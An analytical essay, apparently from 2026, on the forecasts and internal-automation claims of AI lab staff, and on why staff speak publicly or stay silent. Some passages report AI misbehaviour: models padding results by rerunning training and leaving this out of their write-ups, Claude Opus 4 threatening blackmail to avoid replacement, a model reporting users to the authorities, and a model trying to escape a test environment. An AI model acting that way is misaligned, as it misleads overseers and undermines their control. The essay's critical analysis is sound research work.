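
### Do colleagues agree?

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Brockman told journalists at a 3 September briefing that Astra might come to be seen as the arrival of AGI. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. The news aggregator Ainauten noted that Altman had dismissed the term AGI as irrelevant marketing days earlier.

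Altman still used the idea of AGI himself. At a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). He and Brockman may have largely agreed on what Astra could do and disagreed only about whether to call it AGI. Researchers who surveyed them on whether AGI existed would have recorded a sharp split among OpenAI's leaders, but might have found none if they had asked which tasks Astra could do.

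Forecasts from different labs are easier to compare when speakers give dates, and those dates suggest that lab leaders don't simply repeat a shared industry forecast. In the first half of 2025, Amodei expected a critical period from 2026 to 2030 at the latest, while Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years, so their ranges overlap only at 2030. Eighteen months before Hassabis gave that range, Legg, who works under him, had given a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

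### Do interviews match the written positions?

Anthropic's spoken and written forecasts agree fairly well. In February 2025 Amodei, its chief executive, told ChinaTalk that the critical period would come in "2026, 2027, or at the latest, 2030". Seven months later Clark wrote to Congress of "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". Leaving out 2030 can make Anthropic seem more certain than Amodei had sounded, but the two forecasts cover different events. Amodei was describing when the United States and China would contend for the balance of power, which could go on for years after the systems first appear.

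Amodei described the systems' abilities more clearly than Clark did. He compared the AI that companies are trying to build to a country of ten million people, each as able as a Nobel Prize winner in any field. Clark did not define "very powerful". By late 2026, AI was better than the best human experts in parts of mathematics. That might fit Clark's phrase but not Amodei's description, which requires that level in every field.

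Both men used the date to argue for export controls on chips. Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, so the controls could make a lasting difference only if AI became decisive before then. Clark mentioned the 2026–2027 window while warning against exports of Nvidia's H20 chip. A forecast of 2040 would have undermined both arguments. The forecasts may still be sincere, because someone who expected powerful AI by 2027 would also want controls quickly.

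Asked in an October 2025 livestream when AGI would happen, OpenAI's Sam Altman said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and instead gave a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He also expected models to work like research interns within a year, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. At OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026, he announced that the company had reached the research-intern goal (Constantin, 2026, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*).

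A goal differs from a forecast because the people who set it can work towards it and decide when they have reached it. OpenAI worked towards its research intern goal and decided for itself that it had reached it, so its announcement is weaker evidence of good forecasting than an outside judgement would be, although the company did risk being wrong by naming a date.

The March 2028 goal also makes Brockman's claim less dramatic. OpenAI once described AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work", as Futurism recalled. If Brockman is right, OpenAI reached AGI about eighteen months before it hopes to automate its own researchers. That is possible because "most" work need not include AI research, but it means Brockman's AGI is a lower standard than the automated researcher. The automated researcher matters more for safety because it could speed up the development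 of its successors.

### Why some forecasts can't be scored

In early 2026 Altman told *Forbes* that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he withdrew the claim, saying he had meant it as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". He then said reaching AGI would take many medium-sized breakthroughs but probably no big one, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*.

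No evidence could have shown Altman's original statement to be false, because it included no test for AGI and allowed that AGI either existed or almost did. He then said that it had not been a factual claim. Readers know this only because he spoke to *Forbes* again. The magazine's Richard Nieva interviewed him twice in person, according to Stellar Moments' *Is OpenAI Moving Too Fast?* (2026). A podcast host with a single hour would probably have published only the first statement.

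Brockman was evasive in nearly the same way seven months later. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes an account of the September briefing in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any contractual effect. It had legal consequences under OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft. Without that clause, OpenAI can say it has reached AGI without taking on any obligation, and Siegler concludes that the word is now marketing.

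Altman's forecast about robots is much easier to check. In the July podcast he predicted that robotics would have a moment like the launch of ChatGPT within two to three years. For that to count, he said, ordinary people would have to be able to type an instruction themselves and see a robot carry it out, rather than just watch a video of a robot dog. By July 2029 a researcher could look for such a product, find out who can buy it, and try it. People would still argue about price and how difficult the tasks should be, but the forecast could clearly fail.

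Altman could have made his AGI forecast almost as clear. He had already named the two missing abilities, and he had also mentioned the lack of continuous learning in an earlier interview, according to The AI Corner's *Sam Altman on Where AI Is Actually Going*. If he had added a year by which he expected a model to have both abilities, outsiders could have scored his forecast. His descriptions of AGI as "pretty close" in February and "very close" in July would fit its arrival in 2027 or 2032 equally well.

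Standards also shift after a forecast is made. Altman told O'Shaughnessy that people at OpenAI in 2019 would certainly have called today's models AGI. His January 2025 forecast of AGI before 2029 has already come true by that standard, but not by the one he used in July 2026. Heath made a related point in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, about Altman's remark in late 2024 that AGI would come sooner than most people think and "matter much less". An early forecast is easier to meet if AGI means something less significant.

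Probability forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Legg's 50% will score 0.25 either way, so we will learn nothing about his forecasting skill from whether AGI exists in 2028. Separate probabilities for, say, 2026, 2028 and 2032 would have been much more informative.

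### Do short timelines serve fundraising?

In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Futurism responded that this perfectly fitted the company's pitch to investors, which was that it could deliver with more money and computing power. The need for capital has grown since. Altman told Senra that building computing capacity was becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history.

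Altman's dated forecasts have not usually put events too early, which weakens the charge. He expected AI-assisted scientific discovery in 2026, but The AI Corner reports that it arrived in late 2025, when mathematicians began to say that GPT-5.2 had crossed a threshold. According to the same summary, he expected major breakthroughs around 2030, and in mathematics they came about four years sooner. Altman also told O'Shaughnessy that OpenAI had bought too little computing power, although critics at the time had called its purchases reckless. That claim is self-serving, but the forecasts about science are hard to explain as salesmanship, because an executive trying to excite investors would be unlikely to place breakthroughs too far in the future.

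He has also said things that a fundraiser might have left out. In January 2025, when rumours spread that OpenAI had secretly made a breakthrough, he asked fans to lower their expectations. Investors could learn from his August admission that customers change their habits slowly. In December he said he was not very confident that AI could be left to improve itself without something going wrong for people, and he called for limits on how fast and how far this could go. Such limits would restrict the product that investors are paying for, though they might also benefit a company already ahead.

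The forecasts that came true were about particular abilities, such as conversation and scientific discovery. A good record on discoveries in mathematics gives only limited support to a claim about AI that can do everything. A wish to impress investors could also have the most influence on claims that AGI is close or has arrived, because these attract far more attention and are too vague to damage the speaker's credibility.

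The only forecast in the table that was too early predicted upheaval in the software industry. Investors care most about this kind of forecast because it concerns how quickly AI displaces existing businesses, but one case isn't enough to establish a bias. The next deadlines will be more informative because they concern general ability rather than single fields. The window in Anthropic's written forecast closes at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's automated researcher is due three months later.

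## Can outsiders check what staff say about AI doing the lab's own work?

Outsiders have trouble checking claims about how much of a lab's work AI already does. These claims should be easier to check than forecasts, because the work has already happened, but the records are inside the lab and speakers seldom explain what they are counting. In October 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI was writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then narrowed the claim to "many teams". The best outside estimate at the time was that AI wrote about half of the code the company kept. OpenAI and Anthropic have since published measurements with clearer definitions. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as before, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

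### Why faster AI research is a safety concern

A lab that uses AI to build better AI can use the improved version to build the next one even faster. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It could leave governments and safety researchers much less time to respond to each new danger. If progress doubles in speed, AI will advance as much in the two years a law might take to pass as it used to in four.

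OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) warns that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace". Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make all the other risks worse.

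Outsiders see the models that come out of this work, but not how much of the work AI did.

### What Amodei forecast, and what he said when the date came

In an answer about jobs at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would write 90% of the code within three to six months. According to the transcript in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he added that AI might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months, but that programmers would still have to decide what an app should do and judge whether its design was secure.

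In September 2025, when the deadline for his forecast passed, Amodei said that "70, 80, 90% of the code written at Anthropic is written by Claude", and that people had thought the forecast wrong only because Anthropic had not fired 90% of its engineers. But the forecast would also have been wrong if the share of code was 70%, the low end of his range.

In October, Amodei discussed the forecast with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at a conference. He said it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies Anthropic worked with. Benioff asked whether the model was now writing 90% of all Anthropic's code. Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly".

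Benioff's follow-up question drew out the most important qualification, that the claim applied to "many teams". *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, left this out of the headline and changed "many teams" to "most teams" in the text.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, tried to establish the real figure a few weeks after the deadline. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he compared Amodei's statements with what Anthropic employees had told him privately. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of the code on a minority of teams and about 50% across the company. These figures count only merged code, meaning code that engineers add to a shared codebase. AI's share was probably closer to 90% if single-use scripts are included. An Anthropic employee had told a conference that the company-wide figure was 90%,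 which Greenblatt considers plainly false.

Greenblatt's estimate is the best available for that period, but it also depends on insiders. Readers don't know who they were, how many he spoke to, or whether any had seen company-wide data. He also had a small stake in the answer, because he had predicted that Amodei would be wrong.

Greenblatt also roughly scored himself against Amodei. He took Amodei's wording to imply about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, and therefore a 35% chance of missing it. He thinks he would have beaten Amodei by a little over one bit. One bit means giving twice as much probability to what happened, so he would have put the chance of a miss somewhat above 70%. This is a guess made with hindsight, because he had not written down a full set of probabilities in advance.

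Greenblatt read the forecast as being about Anthropic. That reading is generous to Amodei, who was answering a question about jobs, which suggests he meant programmers everywhere. The news site The Information took the wider reading and asked Claude to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F, estimating from industry surveys that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but these estimates are so far below 90% that better data probably wouldn't reverse the grade.

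Greenblatt expected the 90% mark, on a reasonable definition, to take nine to fifteen months, which meant between December 2025 and June 2026. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, posted that AI had written all his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). His post fits Greenblatt's dates, but his habits are a poor guide to the company average because the head of a coding product is one of the people most likely to use it for everything.

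### How one week's work can give four different percentages

Suppose a team at a lab merges 10,000 lines of code in a week, and AI wrote 5,000 of them. AI also writes 40,000 lines of scripts that the engineers run once and delete, and 50,000 lines of drafts that they throw away. Before they had AI, each engineer spent 20 hours a week coding and 20 on design, review and meetings. AI now does half of the coding, which saves each engineer ten hours, but each spends two hours checking its work.

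| What counts | Total | AI's contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines merged | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Lines merged, plus one-off scripts | 50,000 | 45,000 | 90% |
| All lines written, including discarded drafts | 100,000 | 95,000 | 95% |
| Working time saved | 40 hours per engineer | 8 hours | 20% |

The first two percentages match Greenblatt's estimates for Anthropic, and the other numbers are invented. A manager could truthfully give any of the four figures in an interview. The smallest, time saved, matters most for the pace of AI research.

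Work that took 40 hours now takes 32, so the team is 1.25 times as fast. If coding takes a share *c* of the week and AI saves a fraction *s* of that time, the speed-up is 1/(1 − *cs*). When coding is half the job, the team can be at most twice as fast, even if AI writes every line and nobody has to check it.

Greenblatt likewise guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code. One reader objected that anything below a fourfold gain would be surprising, because good engineers merge only code they have checked. By the formula, a fourfold gain is possible only if coding takes up at least three quarters of the job. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported that Claude had raised team productivity at Anthropic roughly tenfold, which would require coding to take up at least nine tenths of the job.

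The formula leaves out some benefits, since AI can also help with design and review, and engineers may use it for projects they would otherwise have skipped. But evidence from outside the labs also suggests that counting lines of code exaggerates the gain. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) cites a paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who found that AI use raised the number of lines of code more than tenfold but had a far smaller effect on the number of software releases.

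### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that the amount of code its researchers produce is easy to count but hard to interpret. It also tracked how long its agents run, and by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), in *Fortune*, described this as more than three days of "research output" for each human day. But OpenAI had measured running time, and an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total.

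A more useful measure is how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, estimates this rate. The table combines figures from The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Tasks given to OpenAI's agents | Completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
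|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs | – | 79% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | – | 25% |

These figures are much easier to interpret than "90% of the code" because they specify the kind of task, the month and what counts as success. But they cover only tasks researchers chose to delegate, and The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed during the year.

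The mix of tasks could greatly affect the overall success rate. If researchers gave agents only the two kinds of work in the bottom rows, and monitoring grew from 10% to 40% of the tasks, overall success would rise from 30% to 47% without the agents getting better at either. OpenAI says monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. But researchers also began delegating longer and more demanding work, which should have lowered success rates. The agents have probably improved, but it is unclear by how much.

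Another difficulty is that OpenAI, for its September report, had an AI system judge whether agents had succeeded, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. If hard tasks are more likely to end unclearly, leaving them out makes agents look better. In the same report, OpenAI less flatteringly disclosed that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

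Some of the more persuasive evidence comes from records kept for other purposes. OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 until one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also fell. Researchers evidently find AI agents useful for fixing broken experiments, and an executive trying to impress listeners would be unlikely to think of falsifying attendance figures.

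The November report also draws on interviews with staff, who complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later. OpenAI decided which remarks to publish, so the complaints are more credible than the praise.

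Anthropic estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude "led". The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person. Only weeks before February, Cherny had said that AI wrote all his code. His statement and the February estimate can both be true, because he was still deciding what the code should do.

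Claude also supplied some of the ratings behind Anthropic's figure, so the company relied partly on its own product to assess that product's contribution.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR came closest to an outside check. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, computing use, staff numbers and employee surveys. METR could therefore compare what employees said with records, which a podcast host cannot do. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

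METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other labs' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it ran no controlled experiment and is confident only that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation.

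Press summaries left out some of these details. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-defined tasks, which are the easiest to score and may be the ones where AI helps most.

Readers also can't check METR's reasoning in full. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that rivals could use it to speed up their own work. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing.

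METR's access also showed a weakness in a formal document. In 2025 Greenblatt wrote that he would believe a specific, precise claim in an Anthropic system card, because such claims are checked more than remarks on stage. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with the private version, which METR also read. The company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

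The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close to 2 that estimate was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

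### Can models invent a training method?

Outsiders can test released models without a lab's permission, although this is getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure".

The research group Epoch AI ran one such test in 2026. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours each on graphics processors and no internet access (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

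Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. Sol's share fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times and excluded gains from outside the task's rules. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described this in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned it only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its own. This is a warning for labs that let AI systems help measure AI's contribution, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, because a model that exaggerates its own results might also grade another model's too generously.

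Two newer models had probably read the human paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several poor results. The models evidently had trouble carrying out the idea even when they had the right one.

The test is hard because it compares AI with a human method that worked well enough to publish. Many human teams with the same budget would also have failed to invent something as good. The test also covers only one method and a few models. Epoch's results are compatible with OpenAI's 46%, since an agent can finish many half-day tasks and still be unable to run a whole research project. When someone says that AI does most of the work at a lab, listeners need to know whether the speaker means half-day tasks or whole research projects.

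### What a research protocol adds to a podcast

Field and colleagues carried out their interviews in August and September 2025, as Amodei's deadline was passing. They invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven worked at leading labs, four were former employees of such labs, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The team found seven of the 25 through relevant papers, eight through conference workshops and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

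Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of fourteen main questions, which the paper reproduces. When a technical term first came up, the interviewer gave everyone the same definition. The researchers spoke anonymously, could skip questions and could review their quotes before publication.

Twenty people gave a clear answer when asked whether companies would release models that can greatly accelerate AI research. Half expected labs to keep such models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government. The paper's abstract gives a different count, in which 17 of all 25 interviewees expected advanced coding or research systems to be "increasingly reserved for internal use". Anyone who quotes the study should specify which figure they mean.

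Those who expected secrecy argued that releasing such a model would help competitors, and that a lab could earn more by using scarce computing power for its own research. One former lab researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. A startup founder disagreed that labs would keep such a model secret, saying they "need to raise another $20 billion every year" and have to show investors growing revenue.

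Podcast listeners hear one guest at a time and don't know how many colleagues disagree. In the study, lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Some participants attributed this difference to lab researchers seeing progress first-hand, while sceptics attributed it to the labs' need to impress investors. A host who interviews only lab staff would hear about a clear path far more often than about major obstacles. Anonymity gives speakers less reason to promote their employer.

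The protocol also has weaknesses. People who agree to an hour-long interview about automated AI research probably take the idea more seriously than the 157 who did not take part. One author developed the categories alone, and Claude, a product of one of the labs under discussion, sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The authors promised to delete the transcripts once the research was complete, so nobody can recheck the sorting, whereas anyone can replay a podcast and hold a named speaker to what they said.

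None of the fourteen questions asked what AI was already doing at the participants' own labs. Seven current employees would have been too few to give a company average. But a researcher who asked staff on twenty teams at one lab what share of last month's merged code AI had written could learn whether "many teams" meant three or fifteen.

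## Why do staff talk to interviewers, and what holds them back?

Lab staff give interviews to attract colleagues, influence policy, and impress customers and investors. Some also speak because their work frightens them. The labs let them express opinions quite freely, even the opinion that AI could kill everyone. Passing on facts about a lab's systems is riskier. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. Named employees therefore tend to offer judgements about the danger, while much of the detail about unreleased models comes from anonymous sources.

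### What speakers hope to gain

Good researchers are scarce, and interviews help labs hire them. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that competition in 2025 drove pay for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Their employers largely let them celebrate results and criticise rivals on X. An OpenAI investor said that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep these researchers. A reputation for caution therefore helps a lab recruit, which is a reason to give less weight to staff's praise of its safety culture. But recruiting talk can also reveal safety concerns, because some engineers are attracted by fast work with little supervision, which worries safety researchers.

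Some speakers want to change policy, as Amodei did when he argued on ChinaTalk for export controls. Others direct their remarks at their own employer. Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some OpenAI researchers openly criticised it. Researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. They have an obvious interest in claiming credit, and an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's technology drove its positions. But the researchers probably did have influence, since a source close to the Trump administration also complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI.

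Staff can also reveal useful facts when they want to impress customers and investors. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI briefed journalists about a mathematical breakthrough. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told them it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra on 28 August. Two days before training began, OpenAI had written that its largest planned training run was on hold. It is unclear whether this was the same run, but the disclosure gave anyone following the pause a reason to ask.

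Both companies were then preparing to go public, Anthropic at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Executives at both were also arguing that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem better at following users' intentions most of the time. That may be true, but it would also appeal to future shareholders.

Conscience is the hardest motive to establish, because any speaker can claim it. The best evidence is what a person gave up to speak, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who put most of his family's wealth at risk, is one of the clearest cases. Most motives are mixed. A warning that AI may soon escape human control can be sincere and still advertise how powerful the speaker's models are. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the labs "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks it would be foolish to ignore them.

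### What a long conversation draws out

In January 2026 Sulaiman Ghori, an engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, appeared on the podcast *Relentless*. He praised his employer and was recruiting for his team. He also said that one person with about 20 AI agents was rebuilding the company's core production APIs, the interfaces through which other software uses its products. IBTimes UK's *The 71-Minute Podcast that Cost an xAI Engineer his Job* quotes him as saying that people had messaged him several times to ask why someone who reported to him wasn't in that day, when the "person" was an AI.

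xAI called such systems "human emulators" and designed them to imitate office workers, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*. They were already at work inside the company.

Ghori described which tasks internal AI does at xAI and how closely people supervise it. Charnock and colleagues want every lab to report this information in writing. The ratio of one person to 20 agents is only a rough measure of supervision, but it concerns a system that matters to customers. The story about the missing colleague shows that some xAI staff could not tell from the organisation chart which of their colleagues were software. A company reviewer would probably have cut it from a formal report because it is embarrassing and contains no measurements. The Information found the podcast notable because people rarely hear about the awkward situations that arise when AI companies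 use their own technology.

Unlike readers of a system card, an informed host can also ask what a claim means, as Marc Benioff did with Amodei's 90% figure. But the guest has to feel comfortable enough to keep talking.

That comfort can also make an answer less reliable. Ghori said xAI had built data centres quickly by using temporary land leases, under an exception that the local government made for carnivals. Briefly's *10 quotes about xAI and Elon Musk* reports that the host, Ti Morse, laughed and asked whether xAI was just a carnival company, and Ghori replied, "It's a carnival company." Anyone who quoted the reply without the laughter would make a joke look like an admission. Ghori, an engineer, had also been at xAI for less than a year and may have known about the leases only from colleagues. He said "I assume" when he predicted that they would become permanent. His account of the agents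 deserves more trust, because he worked with them.

### Did the podcast cost Ghori his job?

Ghori left xAI within days of the episode. The IBTimes UK headline attributes his departure to the podcast, but the article says only that many people believe xAI let him go for being too candid. xAI and Musk had not commented.

The timing supports the headline, since people who plan to resign seldom recruit for their own team the week before. But xAI was losing many people for other reasons. Greg Yang, a co-founder, stepped down a day after Ghori to recover from Lyme disease. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the general counsel, the chief financial officer and the head of product engineering had also left within the past year. With so many departures, the fact that one followed a podcast is weak evidence that the podcast caused it. The case may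 still discourage other engineers from giving interviews, because they will remember the headline.

### Does publishing bad news cost a lab more?

Labs have some reason to fear their own formal reports. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a 120-page system card that described a test scenario at a fictional company. The model read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. Testers prompted it to think about the long-term consequences of its situation, and it frequently threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer kept it running.

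In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) recounts the headlines that followed, which said that Claude "resorted to blackmail" and "will scheme". People on social media also attacked Anthropic over a different test, in which Claude reported its users' unethical conduct to the authorities. Some said the results made them distrust both Claude and the company. Goldman worried that other labs would see this and disclose less.

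The evidence that the Claude headlines made labs more reticent is thin. Goldman's examples are OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card and Google's publication of a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model. Those happened in April and March, before the headlines, so the headlines can't have caused them. OpenAI opened a web page with more of its safety results in the same month as the Claude card. Anthropic's 2026 card for Opus 5.5 still gave the rate at which the model tried to escape a test environment. The backlash clearly hurt, but competition and the cost of preparing reports may explain more of the labs' silence.

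Giving the same news in an interview would probably not have protected Anthropic from the blackmail headlines, since Saachi Jain's remarks about GPT-6.1 Astra also became more sinister when another outlet repeated them. Readers who doubted the blackmail headlines could learn from the system card that the company was fictional, but those who doubted the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra had no such document to check.

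### Shows that labs own

A lab that dislikes how others present its news can buy or make its own programme. OpenAI (2026) announced on 2 April that it had bought the Technology Business Programming Network (TBPN), a live talk show that John Coogan and Jordi Hays host for three hours every weekday. OpenAI promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. The same announcement said the team would also help OpenAI with communications and marketing, and would report to Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer.

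The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* argues that these promises contradict each other, because a show that answers to a company's communications chief can't be independent. The argument is stronger because the hosts now depend financially on the company they are supposed to question. TBPN earned about $5 million from advertising in 2025 and expected more than $30 million in 2026, but OpenAI decided to close the advertising business.

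Sam Altman said he didn't expect the tech talk show TBPN to go any easier on OpenAI after OpenAI bought it (Axios, *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN*, 2026). Someone could test this by comparing the questions that guests from OpenAI faced before and after the sale. The comparison should leave out the months just before the sale, since co-host Jordi Hays said the team had got to know Altman and had been struck by OpenAI's openness to feedback.

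Listeners can tell who makes *The OpenAI Podcast* from its name. TBPN kept its name when its owner changed in April 2026, so someone who finds a clip needs to check whether it dates from before or after the change. If an OpenAI employee reveals a damaging fact on TBPN, it is as credible as it was under the previous owner, but a reassuring fact now needs more support because the host has less reason to challenge it. Staff of rival labs may also be warier of talking there, which would make the show less useful for comparing companies.

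### Exit agreements and the 2024 letter

OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused in 2024. *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, a set of case studies by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, puts the equity he risked at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements.

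AIWI also repeats a claim from an online forum that the agreements had bound more than 500 former employees, and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The second number is weak evidence of how many remain bound, since most people have no reason to announce a release. If the first number is roughly right, interviews with former OpenAI staff from before mid-2024 need to be read carefully, because a guest who didn't criticize the company may have signed an agreement not to.

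In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" (quoted in Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). Laws that protect people who report crimes did not help them, because the risks they feared were not illegal.

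About half of the letter's signatories withheld their names, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The letter asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". This request would have covered a frank podcast interview. OpenAI replied that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee that included board members. Both are for raising concerns inside the company, so the reply did not address the signatories' wish to speak in public.

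OpenAI has since published its policy on raising concerns. AIWI found gaps in the 2024 version. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, and replaced it with a 13-page version in 2026. Other labs were less open. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it had a whistleblowing policy but kept it private because it "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since a policy for employees can still be public. The Chinese lab Zhipu AI preferred not to answer.

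### Do staff trust the internal channels?

Many insiders who spoke to AIWI in 2025 did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected to be penalized subtly, rather than dismissed, for using it. People who talk to a whistleblowing charity probably trust their employers less than their colleagues do, so we can't infer from these remarks what most staff think. AIWI and Coventry University have designed a survey of lab staff that could reach a broader group, but it will not compare companies, so outsiders would still not know which lab's system works. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign aimed at its employees.

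A lawsuit from 2026 would worry someone deciding whether to complain internally. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, sued the company in June. He says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in its chatbot Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He claims that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on safety.

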